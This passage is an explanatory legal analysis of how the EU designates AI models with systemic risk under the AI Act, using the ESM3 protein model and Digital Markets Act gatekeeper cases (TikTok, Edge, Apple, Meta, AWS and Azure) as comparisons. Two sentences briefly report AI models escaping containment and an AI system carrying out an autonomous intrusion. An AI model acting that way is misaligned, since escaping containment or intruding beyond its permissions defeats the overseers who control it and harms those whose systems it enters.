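A provider that thinks the decision is wrong can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The duties continue in the meantime unless a court suspends them. EU judges check the facts, the procedure and the reasoning, but on complex technical questions they usually intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error. The Commission has wide discretion because the seven criteria have no weights, but it still has to explain why the model is equivalent to the most advanced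 ones.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model once six months have passed since the designation. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so the provider cannot just repeat arguments the Commission has already rejected. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

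Suppose the panel sends a complete alert about a model on 1 March. The AI Office has until 15 March to decide whether to investigate. If the Commission designates the model on 1 July, the extra duties apply from that date, and the provider has until about the beginning of September to challenge the designation in court. From 1 January, the provider can request reassessment, for example because several rivals have released much better models since July.

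### Should the Commission designate ESM3?

The most detailed public argument about a particular model concerns ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Given partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, the models fill in the rest, which lets users design new proteins. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.

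In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission could designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), even though the model is below 10^25 operations and the presumption does not apply. They base this on ESM3's strength in protein design and on Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. They divide a biological weapons attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponization. The Act's recitals name lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk.

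The main obstacle they identify is that the Commission can designate only *general-purpose* models. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, largely because the Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as the sign of generality.

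#### ESM3 against the criteria

The paper gives training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data, the usual formula gives 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11, or about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, for one pass through the data. The smallest version would have needed about 165 passes to reach the published figure, whereas the largest, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed between two and three.

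Qureshi and colleagues base their case on the small version, which a malicious user could copy and run. By this estimate, its training compute is far below even the 10^23 operations in the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model, and it also fails the language part of that test. The largest version meets the compute part and used about a tenth of the training compute needed for the systemic-risk presumption.

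Annex XIII's criteria on parameters, data and compute therefore give little support for designating any version of ESM3. Criterion (d) gives the most support, because ESM3 handles the kind of data that the annex names. The annex also refers to the state of the art for each type of data, so the Commission can compare ESM3 with other protein models, where it looks advanced, and not only with chatbots. The evidence on criterion (e) is mixed. ESM3 performs several protein tasks well, but the paper's ratings of its danger are its authors' judgments, which they acknowledge they did not test empirically. They also note that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The paper gives no user numbers for criteria (f) and (g).

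ESM3 also dates from 2024. The Commission would have to compare it with the leading models at the time of the decision, and a protein model that was exceptional in 2024 may no longer stand out by then.

#### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act's text supports ESM3's critics on this question more than the guidelines do. One recital suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has that many parameters. Qureshi and colleagues also list tasks that look distinct, including generating sequences, predicting structures and labeling functions. The guidelines themselves call for a case-by-case assessment.

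The best reply is that all of these tasks concern proteins. The Commission chose language as its test because language models can communicate, store knowledge and reason, which lets them work in almost any field. It gives models of physical systems as an example of models outside the definition. If handling several related scientific tasks were enough, many specialist tools would count as general-purpose models, and the word "general" would exclude very little.

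The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII is consistent with this reply, because it could refer to a language model that can also read and write genetic or protein sequences. Such a model would be general-purpose under any definition, and its biological abilities would be a good reason to designate it.

If the Commission designated ESM3 today, the decision would therefore be open to challenge before the Commission considered whether the model is dangerous. Designation might also achieve little. A typical safeguard would restrict who can use the model, but people can already download the smallest version, and the larger versions are already behind filters.

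Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably combined with revising the guidelines to recognize generality within a specialized field. The current designation power covers models below the compute threshold but not those too specialized to count as general-purpose. Their more robust option would address this gap by amending Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, though this would take longer. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

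The scientific panel is well placed to consider the question because one of its members, Cassidy Nelson, co-wrote the 2020 study that the paper's chain of steps is based on.

### No recorded use so far

As of early December 2026, there is no official record of the Commission designating a model, publishing the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, or receiving an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission's August announcement that enforcement had begun describes the duties for systemic-risk models but mentions no designated model or list. The panel's page, updated on 5 November, includes alerts among the panel's tasks but does not report any. Some unsigned web pages describe a decision on three models in June 2026, but no official source confirms it.

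The panel is also new. The Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that its members first met in person on 23 November. By then, they had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment, and were still deciding the scope of their initial work on biological and other risks.

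The evidence is stronger for designations than for alerts, because a designated model should normally appear on the public list. The panel's rules require it to publish opinions and recommendations, with some exceptions, but do not specifically mention alerts. The AI Office could conceivably have received an alert and closed it without announcing it.

The Commission has not published the list, although its duty to do so has applied since August 2025. The Act sets no date for the first version. Without the list, companies that build on a model cannot easily check whether its provider has the extra duties, and outsiders cannot see how the Commission is applying the criteria.

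### What an unused power does

A designation power can influence developers even if the Commission never uses it. Without this power, a developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, improve the model by other means and be sure of avoiding the extra duties. Because the Commission could designate the model anyway, the developer might adopt the safeguards early or talk to the AI Office before release.

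The threat of designation is fairly mild, however, because one under Article 52(4) imposes no penalty for the period before the decision. A developer can therefore wait and start complying only if the Commission acts. The threat of a fine for failing to report high-impact capabilities is more serious, but only if the Commission can prove that the model had them.

The AI Office would also have to assemble most of the evidence itself, with limited capacity. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has done some groundwork. Its Joint Research Centre brought together experts to develop methods for telling when a model might pose systemic risk, and the European Commission (2025) lists six resulting reports.

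Most developers face little uncertainty, because they know their models are far from the frontier. The uncertainty is greater for developers whose models are unusually efficient, very popular or strong in a dangerous field. They cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate their models, because the seven criteria have no weights, and there are no earlier decisions to use for comparison. They may have to tell investors and customers that the extra duties could apply at any time. The Commission would help these developers by publishing a few well-reasoned decisions, including decisions *not* to designate.

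A decision about an individual model is also more open to political influence than a numerical threshold that applies to every model. Hacker and colleagues report earlier criticism that vague criteria could lead to "uneven, politically influenced designations". Many leading developers are American or Chinese, and their governments could treat the designation of one company's model as a hostile act, especially if the Commission had not designated a similar European model. A power that the Commission has never used is particularly easy to bargain away, because nobody else can tell whether the Commission has promised not to use it or has simply found no suitable cases.

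There is also pressure in the other direction. After an AI system carried out an autonomous intrusion shortly before enforcement began, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The Commission does not seem to have ruled out individual designation in general for fear of political trouble, since it has turned to a comparable power in the Digital Markets Act for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It could make its decisions on AI models easier to predict and defend by using a delegated act to specify Annex XIII further, for instance by naming the tests it will rely on for each type of data. It would lose some flexibility, because developers would then know which tests their models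 must score low on to avoid designation.

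## Digital Markets Act gatekeepers: rebuttals tested in court

No AI developer has publicly tried to rebut the AI Act's presumption, but platform firms have contested a very similar one since 2023. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platform firms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must, for instance, let people change default settings that steer them toward its own products. The DMA presumes a firm is a gatekeeper once it passes certain numerical thresholds, and the clause that lets the firm argue otherwise shares much of its wording with Article 52 of the AI Act. EU judges have reviewed one rebuttal that failed and one that succeeded.

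### The three presumptions and the rebuttal clause

The DMA's duties apply to "core platform services", such as social networks, browsers, search engines and app stores. Article 3(1) sets three qualitative requirements for designating a firm as a gatekeeper, and Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each. The General Court (2024), which hears challenges to Commission decisions, lists them in its judgment on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

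| Requirement in Article 3(1) | Numbers that raise the presumption in Article 3(2) |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, *or* a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
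| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

A firm that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. When it notifies, the firm can argue under Article 3(5) that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements in Article 3(1) because of the circumstances in which its service operates. The Commission may reject the arguments straight away if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do call the presumptions into question, it may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months, and gather evidence from other companies.

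Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* gives examples of all three possible outcomes. The Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments and accepted Samsung's about its browser, both without an investigation. It investigated Microsoft's arguments about its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and Apple's about iMessage. Every firm that reached an investigation avoided designation for the service in question, so the decision on whether to investigate has mattered more than the investigation itself.

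### Why ByteDance's rebuttal failed

ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023, and the Commission designated it two months later. By the time the case reached the General Court, the company accepted that it had met all the thresholds. TikTok was available in every EU country and had 125 million monthly end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the number required. The main issue left was whether ByteDance's arguments were strong enough to call the presumptions into question.

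#### Low EU turnover and a Chinese market value

ByteDance's turnover in the EU was below €7.5 billion, so it met the first presumption only because of its market value, which ByteDance said came mainly from its business in China. The Commission dismissed the turnover figure as irrelevant because a firm has to meet only one of the two financial thresholds.

The General Court held that this was a legal error. Low turnover cannot defeat the presumption by itself, because that would turn two alternative thresholds into a requirement to meet both. But together with other evidence, it could help show that a firm has little presence in the EU and little prospect of making money from its users there.

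ByteDance's other evidence was too weak to rebut the presumption. The source of its value did not matter, because a firm can use wealth from China to expand in Europe. ByteDance said its Asian businesses faced cultural and regulatory barriers in Europe, but it had to prove that these barriers stopped it from benefiting from its wealth there, and TikTok's rapid growth suggested they did not. The General Court therefore upheld the Commission's conclusion despite the error.

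#### Users who are also on other platforms

ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because its users "multi-home", meaning they use several competing services. About 82% of TikTok's end users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance reasoned that businesses did not depend on TikTok if they could reach the same people elsewhere.

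The General Court replied that using several networks at once (multi-homing) is normal for social network users. On every network in ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of end users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough for a rebuttal, almost no social network could be a gateway, although the DMA expressly covers social networks. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected the Philadelphia banks' argument about their 40 competitors for much the same reason.

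The figures also did not show how much people used each network. The Commission had found that end users, especially young people, spent more time on TikTok than on its rivals, and a business needs a TikTok account to reach TikTok's users on the platform. The percentages differed because Facebook and Instagram came first, so many people who joined TikTok were already using them.

ByteDance said it lacked an "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's, but it mostly asserted this rather than supporting it with a description of its EU services and how they fitted together. In any case, TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in a few years.

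The company's evidence of low advertising revenue also failed to rebut the presumption. The Commission was wrong to dismiss it as irrelevant on the ground that the DMA treats advertising as a separate type of service. But this error did not change the result either, because the evidence did not cover businesses that reach customers on TikTok without buying advertisements, for example by posting their own videos.

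#### A recent arrival

TikTok launched in the EU in its current form in August 2018. ByteDance presented itself as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose copies of its short-video format, Reels and Shorts, had attracted many users. The General Court answered that a challenger can become a gatekeeper. The DMA is meant above all to let firms that are not gatekeepers compete, so competition from Meta and Alphabet did not show that smaller firms could compete. ByteDance also pointed to the users who had left TikTok, but at least as many had joined.

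ByteDance also argued on policy grounds that designation would impose heavy costs on a challenger, contrary to the DMA's purpose. The General Court held that a rebuttal must relate directly to at least one of the three presumptions, though it does not have to rely on numbers. General objections to designating a firm like ByteDance did not qualify.

#### Evidence that came too late

In court, ByteDance presented a new calculation that put TikTok's share of the combined end users of nine platforms at only 5% to 10%. The General Court refused to consider it because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. A firm can introduce new evidence in court only to answer a point in the Commission's decision that it had no earlier chance to address. The comparison was also flawed because it included YouTube, which the DMA puts in a different category from social networks.

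The Commission also breached ByteDance's right to be heard by stating in its decision that the company had an ecosystem without first giving it a chance to respond. But most of the Commission's reasoning assumed that ByteDance had no ecosystem, so a response would not have helped. The General Court upheld the designation in July 2024 despite finding this breach and two legal errors.

### How convincing a rebuttal has to be

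ByteDance argued that raising "doubts", or presenting prima facie evidence, should oblige the Commission to investigate. The General Court set a higher standard, based on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). A firm must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question. However, the court also said that the Commission could not demand evidence that settled the matter "once and for all", and that a firm need not take excessive or unrealistic steps.

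ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The court's Grand Chamber, a large panel of judges, heard the case in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). It was the first gatekeeper case to reach the court.

At the hearing, ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, with a less demanding one for firms that only want an investigation. It said such a firm should have to rebut only the *use of the presumption*, and could argue against designation itself during the investigation. Wolters Kluwer's commentator finds this reasonable, because a firm with one chance to file cannot know how much evidence it will need. But the commentator thinks ByteDance's reading would not lower the standard much, since "manifestly" is demanding enough without "exceptionally".

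Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges but does not decide the case, gave his opinion on 15 October 2026. He recommended dismissing the appeal and keeping the "high degree of plausibility" standard (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). He wrote that the arguments have to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" "unfortunate".

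Biondi thinks the Commission cannot reject a firm's arguments without investigating them if they are strong enough, which would give firms a new protection. The DMA says that the Commission "may" open an investigation in such cases, and the Commission maintained at the hearing that it was free to decide. On timing, however, Biondi is as strict as the General Court and would require firms to submit all their rebuttal evidence with the notification.

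The Court of Justice had asked Biondi to consider only some of ByteDance's arguments, so the opinion does not cover three parts of the company's case. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

### How Microsoft's rebuttal succeeded

Microsoft notified the Commission on the same day as ByteDance, and its Edge browser also met the thresholds. The Commission found Microsoft's rebuttal strong enough to justify an investigation, which it opened in September 2023. It questioned competing browser companies, business users, website owners and developers. PPC Land (2026) reports that fewer than a third of the business users and other participants considered Edge important or crucial. The Commission closed the investigation in February 2024 without designating Microsoft for Edge.

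The most important evidence was Edge's low share of web page views in Europe, which was 5.8% in December 2022, compared with 59% for Google's Chrome and 22% for Apple's Safari. The Commission accepted that Edge had many end users but considered its usage low relative to other browsers.

The Commission's second reason was that Microsoft does not fully control how Edge works. Edge relies on Blink, the part of the Chromium project that turns a website's code into the page people see. Microsoft can propose changes to Blink, but a project administrator has to approve them.

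The third reason concerned Microsoft's ecosystem. Windows computers come with Edge installed and open many links in it by default. Yet on Windows, people spent only 20% to 30% of their browsing time in Edge, compared with 50% to 60% in Chrome. The Commission concluded that Microsoft's advantages had not made Edge an important gateway.

ByteDance cited the Microsoft decision in its own case. The General Court replied that Edge was a tenth the size of Chrome, and Bing was 25 times smaller than Google's search engine, while TikTok was about half the size of Facebook. Microsoft had also given the Commission figures on its share of all browser and search activity, which ByteDance had not done for social networks. The cases suggest that a service a tenth the size of the leader can qualify for an exemption and one half its size probably cannot, but they do not establish a threshold between the two.

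#### Opera's challenge

Opera, a Norwegian browser company, sued to overturn the Commission's decision not to designate Edge. Designation would have required Microsoft to show its users a screen offering a choice of browsers, probably including Opera.

The Commission argued that Opera had no right to sue, partly because it had been slow to answer questions during the investigation and had given incomplete answers. The General Court disagreed. It held that the decision concerned Opera "directly and individually", the test for challenging a decision addressed to someone else (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24*, press release, 2 September 2026). A firm that wins an exemption has no reason to challenge it, so if rivals could not sue either, the Commission could accept weak rebuttals with little risk of court review.

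Opera lost on every point of substance. PPC Land describes its main arguments:

- **Market shares.** The DMA's preamble excludes economic arguments about how to define a market, and Opera said that the Commission had made one by comparing browsers' usage. The General Court held that comparing the size of services does not require the Commission to define a market.
- **Personal computers.** Opera said that Edge was important on personal computers even if it was not important overall, since people with a new Windows machine use Edge to download any other browser. The General Court replied that the DMA treats web browsers as a single category, whatever device they run on, and that Chrome and Firefox had overcome this obstacle.
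- **Blink.** Anyone can modify a copy of Blink because it is open source. But Microsoft had adopted it because many websites worked badly with its own software, and moving away from Blink could bring that problem back.

The General Court also ruled that the Commission must investigate diligently and impartially, using its own powers to establish the relevant facts instead of relying only on what the firm submits. At the ByteDance hearing, the Commission had emphasized that the burden of proof stays with the firm throughout. The two positions are compatible, since the Commission has to help look for evidence but the firm can still lose if the evidence falls short.

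### Meta and Apple

On 3 June 2026, the General Court annulled the European Commission's designation of Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods, but upheld its designation of Messenger. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) treated the result as a setback for the Commission. PPC Land attributes the different outcomes to evidence, reading the 2026 rulings to mean that the Commission's classification of a service survives only when it rests on evidence about that particular service.

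Apple lost its challenge on 8 July, when the General Court held that the versions of the App Store for its various devices count as one service, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

These disputes matter for rebuttals because the definition of a service affects how many users it has. If the General Court had treated each version of the App Store as a separate service, Apple could have argued that the smaller ones did not have enough users. The definition also limited ByteDance's arguments. ByteDance did not challenge the Commission's finding that TikTok is a social network and not a video-sharing service, so the General Court would not let it argue that people hardly used TikTok "as a social network".

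### Does the need for speed justify the rules?

Schrepel, who studies competition law, objects that the DMA reverses the way EU competition law normally works. Under Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty, which prohibits abuse of a dominant market position, the Commission must prove an infringement. A very large market share counts as evidence of dominance, but the firm can contest it under the ordinary rules of evidence. The Commission has to analyze certain evidence the firm submits, and the firm can bring new evidence to the General Court.

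Under Biondi's reading of the DMA, by contrast, the firm bears the burden of proof, must meet a high standard and must submit all its evidence at the start. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. He mainly criticises the law, since he regards the reversal as part of the DMA's design and not a mistake by Biondi.

EU lawmakers wanted a faster process than ordinary competition cases allow. According to the General Court, they had found that such cases begin only after the conduct in question and require long investigations of complicated facts. They also wanted to cover firms that are powerful without being dominant in the legal sense. The presumptions let the Commission designate such firms quickly because it does not have to prove every element first.

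Courthouse News reports that ByteDance's lawyers accused the Commission of using a law meant for large, entrenched companies against firms still trying to establish themselves in the market. The Commission answered that it has to act before a fast-growing platform like TikTok becomes too powerful to challenge.

Speed is a good reason for short deadlines and for putting the burden on the firm, which knows most about its own service. Weaker protections are also easier to defend here than under Article 102, because a designation does not accuse the firm of wrongdoing or fine it. But speed does not fully explain why a firm cannot bring new evidence to court, because the designation is normally already in force by then and considering the evidence would not delay the firm's duties. A better reason is that firms might otherwise save their best evidence for court, where the Commission would have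 less opportunity to investigate it. A court could prevent this by excluding only evidence the firm could reasonably have submitted earlier, which would still have excluded ByteDance's comparison of nine platforms.

### What carries over to the AI Act

The AI Act's rebuttal clause copies much of the DMA's, but with some important differences.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
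|---|---|---|
| Timing | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| Form | "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | "sufficiently substantiated arguments" |
| Purpose | "to demonstrate that, exceptionally" | "to demonstrate that, exceptionally" |
| What the party has met | "all the thresholds" | "that requirement" |
| Accepted grounds | "the circumstances in which the relevant core platform service operates" | the model's "specific characteristics" |
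| What it must disprove | That it meets the requirements for a gatekeeper | That the model presents systemic risks |
| Strength of the arguments | Must "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | No equivalent in the Act, though the Commission's guidelines use similar words |
| If the arguments are weak | The Commission "may" reject them | The Commission "shall" reject them |
| If the arguments are strong | The Commission "may" open a market investigation | No separate investigation stage |

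#### Timing

The rule on timing is the most likely to carry over to AI developers because the wording is identical. It would be harsher for them because they have two weeks to notify the Commission, compared with two months for platform firms, and may have to do so before they finish training the model. ByteDance also had at least four meetings with the Commission before it filed.

An AI developer could argue for a more lenient reading. The General Court relied partly on the Commission's short deadline for designating gatekeepers, whereas Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline for deciding on a rebuttal. The court also relied on detailed filing rules that apply only under the DMA. Until a court accepts this argument, a developer would be unwise to leave anything out of its notification.

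#### The standard of proof

The "high degree of plausibility" standard is less certain to carry over to the AI Act. The General Court based it on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 of the Act contains only "exceptionally". If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi's criticism of how the General Court used "exceptionally", the standard will depend more heavily on "manifestly", the word missing from Article 52, and that could help developers.

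A court could reasonably require more proof from an AI developer than from a firm under the DMA. A firm that meets the DMA's standard gets an investigation, during which the Commission collects more evidence, while an AI developer has to win its whole case with one filing. But the Commission used the DMA's wording in its own guidelines, and it would struggle to justify a stricter test than the one it announced. A standard close to the DMA's therefore seems the most likely result.

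In Biondi's view, strong arguments oblige the Commission to investigate under the DMA, but the AI Act has no direct equivalent of that obligation. The Commission's duty to examine the facts diligently and impartially still applies under the AI Act, because the General Court based it on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as well as the DMA. If a developer submits credible test results, the Commission should at least examine them properly, and it could run its own tests.

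#### Useful evidence

Microsoft's comparison of Edge with its competitors is a good model for AI developers, who also have to show how far behind the leaders they are. A developer should explain why its chosen competitors are a fair comparison. ByteDance's experience suggests that general arguments about compliance costs or helping smaller competitors will fail.

Low usage, Microsoft's best evidence, would help an AI developer much less. Rebuttals under the AI Act are based on the characteristics of the model, not on the circumstances in which a service operates, as they are under the DMA, and a model that few people use can still be highly capable.

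The Edge case also leaves open how to treat a model that is mediocre overall but excellent in one field. The General Court assessed Edge across all devices because the DMA treats browsers as one category. A developer might ask the Commission to likewise judge its model by its average performance. But the AI Act targets large-scale harm, and a model skilled in one field, such as biology or hacking, could cause such harm even if its average score is low.

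#### Errors, delays and rivals

The General Court's approach to the Commission's errors will probably carry over to AI cases, since it applies throughout EU law. A developer that finds a mistake in a decision will also have to show that the mistake could have affected the outcome.

Platform firms have more to gain from filing a rebuttal than AI developers do. Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for Edge during the investigation, and a firm has six months to comply once designated. Even a rebuttal that fails after an investigation therefore delays the duties by several months. An AI developer must comply while the Commission considers its arguments, so a weak rebuttal gains it no time.

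Competitors would find it harder to challenge an accepted rebuttal under the AI Act than under the Digital Markets Act. Opera could sue because it stood to gain users from a browser choice screen. The AI Act's extra duties give a competitor no comparable benefit. A competitor that has these duties could complain that its exempt rival has lower costs, but it is unclear whether a court would consider that enough. The competitor might not know about the exemption, because the Commission does not have to list the models it has exempted.

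## Amazon and Microsoft cloud services: designation below the user thresholds

Unlike the platform firms that sought exemptions in the rebuttal cases, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure have not met the DMA's numerical thresholds. They are the two largest cloud computing services in the EU, renting out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Since November 2025, the Commission has been investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for these services anyway. Its power to do so serves the same purpose as the AI Act's power to designate a model below 10^25 operations, but the cloud investigation provides an actual case to study.

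### Why the user counts miss cloud services

Amazon and Microsoft both meet the DMA's financial thresholds, and both are already gatekeepers for other services, including Amazon's marketplace and Microsoft's Windows. Their cloud services fall short of the DMA's two user thresholds, one for end users and one for business users. *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics that opposes the designations, explains that large numbers of both kinds of user suggest that a service connects two groups who depend on it to reach each other, as an app store connects developers with phone owners.

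Suppose a retailer runs its shopping app on AWS. The shoppers deal only with the retailer, so they do not count as end users of AWS, even though an AWS outage would stop them shopping. The retailer probably does not count as a business user either, because the DMA's annex on counting users includes only businesses that themselves provide cloud services from the provider's infrastructure. AWS can therefore miss a threshold of 10,000 business users in a region where more than half of businesses rely on the cloud.

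Yet the DMA lists cloud computing among its core platform services. If meeting the quantitative thresholds were the only route to designation, that listing would have very little effect. Even ICLE accepts that cloud services are eligible for designation, partly because the DMA's preamble refers to services with the capacity to "affect" many end users, which can happen indirectly.

### What the Commission has to prove

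Article 3(8) of the DMA covers a firm that meets the three qualitative requirements for a gatekeeper but misses one or more of the numbers. The Commission must first hold a market investigation under Article 17(1). According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it looks at factors such as:

- the provider's size and number of users
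- network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it
- advantages of scale and scope
- lock-in and the cost of switching to a competitor
- whether the company combines many businesses or controls several stages of supply

These factors have no set weights, much like the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. They are evidence for the DMA's three requirements (market impact, gateway and entrenched position), which the Commission must establish separately for each service. The Commission bears the burden of proof throughout, so weak evidence on any one requirement should be enough for the firm to avoid designation.

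Under Article 17(1), the Commission must try to finish its market investigation within twelve months. This is a target, and a late decision would probably still be valid, although ICLE treats the twelve months as a binding deadline.

The Commission had used Article 3(8) only once before, in April 2024, for iPadOS, the operating system on Apple's tablets. Apple had about eleven times the required number of business users, and its end users were close to the threshold and expected to rise. For AWS and Azure, the Commission cannot rely on either user number.

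### From the opening to December 2026

The European Commission opened the two investigations on 18 November 2025 (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). According to Stan (*The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, 2026), several major outages had recently drawn attention to the risk of relying on a few providers. The Commission opened a third investigation the same day into whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. The Dutch competition authority joined the investigating team, which gathered evidence from business users, competitors and others.

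On 25 June 2026, the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that they should be designated as gatekeepers for cloud computing. The companies could then inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. Clubic's *Amazon et Microsoft bientôt « gatekeepers »* (2026) put the consultation period at 60 days, which would have ended in late August, but ICLE expected the replies in the autumn.

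Most of what is publicly known about the companies' case comes from statements they made at the time. Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, quotes AWS as saying that the EU already regulates the cloud through its Data Act and that a second layer of rules would undermine European competitiveness. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud service and its Gemini AI models. Amazon also published a paper in June arguing that cloud services have no gateway function.

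On 2 October, Bloomberg reported that the Commission had a draft decision and planned to designate both services in November. Its sources warned that the date could slip (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). It evidently did, since the twelve months ran out on 18 November and the Commission had still not announced a decision by 6 December. By then, two unnamed sources had told Reuters that designation was coming (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*).

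### The evidence and the part AI plays in it

The Commission gives no market shares or user numbers in its published summary, and it qualifies most of its findings with "appear" or "seem". It cites the services' large turnover, their capacity and investment, which have outpaced competitors', and how costly customers find it to leave. It also notes that both services have led the EU market for many years.

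The Commission found that a provider's AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud service. It also found that AI is greatly increasing demand for computing, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep a large share of the new demand within their own ecosystems. If these findings are right, AI is strengthening the two companies' hold on the market.

ICLE thinks the market is much more open than that. AWS's share of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, while Microsoft's rose to 21% and Google's reached 14%. AI demand has also helped Oracle and specialist providers called "neoclouds", which now have about 5% of the market. In a 2026 survey of 753 people who make decisions about cloud services, 83% ran some or significant workloads on AWS and 79% did so on Azure, which means many organizations use both.

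These figures support Amazon's case more than Microsoft's. Amazon's share fell from 32% to 28% while the market grew, so it must have won less than 28% of the growth. That counts against the theory that AI demand is entrenching it. Microsoft's rising share fits the theory better. But the figures are worldwide and cover all cloud infrastructure, so they cannot show who is winning AI customers in the EU. AWS's share also fell slowly, and AWS was still the largest provider at the end of the period.

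The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that use two clouds often run different programs on each. A company may be free to choose where to put its next project and still find it very expensive to move an old one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that both Amazon and Microsoft had significant and entrenched market power in the UK. ICLE answers that the authority's board later settled for voluntary commitments, but that decision was about the remedy and left the finding in place.

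The Commission's case looks weakest on the gateway requirement. AWS's size shows that it is important, but many important suppliers, such as electricity companies, are not gateways to anyone's customers. A business needs a TikTok account to reach people on TikTok, but a retailer that moved its app from AWS to Google Cloud would still reach the same shoppers. The Commission's best reply is probably that moving is expensive. If the retailer cannot realistically leave AWS, then AWS does in practice stand between it and its customers, but the Commission would need evidence of how many businesses are in this position.

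The Digital Markets Act allows the European Commission to designate a firm that will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future, so the Commission could rely partly on a forecast about AI. But when the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, it criticized the Commission for treating a change in the facts in a "vague and hypothetical" way. A prediction that AI will lock customers in would face the same criticism unless the Commission explained how and roughly when this would happen.

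### How much longer it takes without a presumption

TikTok, whose owner the Commission designated through the presumption, makes a useful comparison.

| | TikTok | AWS and Azure |
|---|---|---|
| What began the case | ByteDance's own notification | The Commission's choice to investigate |
| What the Commission had to establish | That TikTok met the numbers and the rebuttal was too weak | All three requirements, for each service |
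| Where most evidence came from | User counts and arguments from ByteDance | Customers, competitors and the companies themselves |
| Who loses if the evidence falls short | ByteDance | The Commission |
| Time to a decision | About two months | Over twelve months, with no decision announced by 6 December 2026 |
| Time to comply after designation | Six months | Six months |

The cloud investigations had already lasted about six times as long as the 45 working days the Commission has to designate a firm that meets the thresholds. In the meantime, Amazon and Microsoft have no gatekeeper duties for cloud computing. If the Commission designated them at the end of December 2026, the duties would apply from the end of June 2027, more than nineteen months after the investigations opened. Either company could also challenge the designation in court.

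### Does this defeat the purpose of the thresholds?

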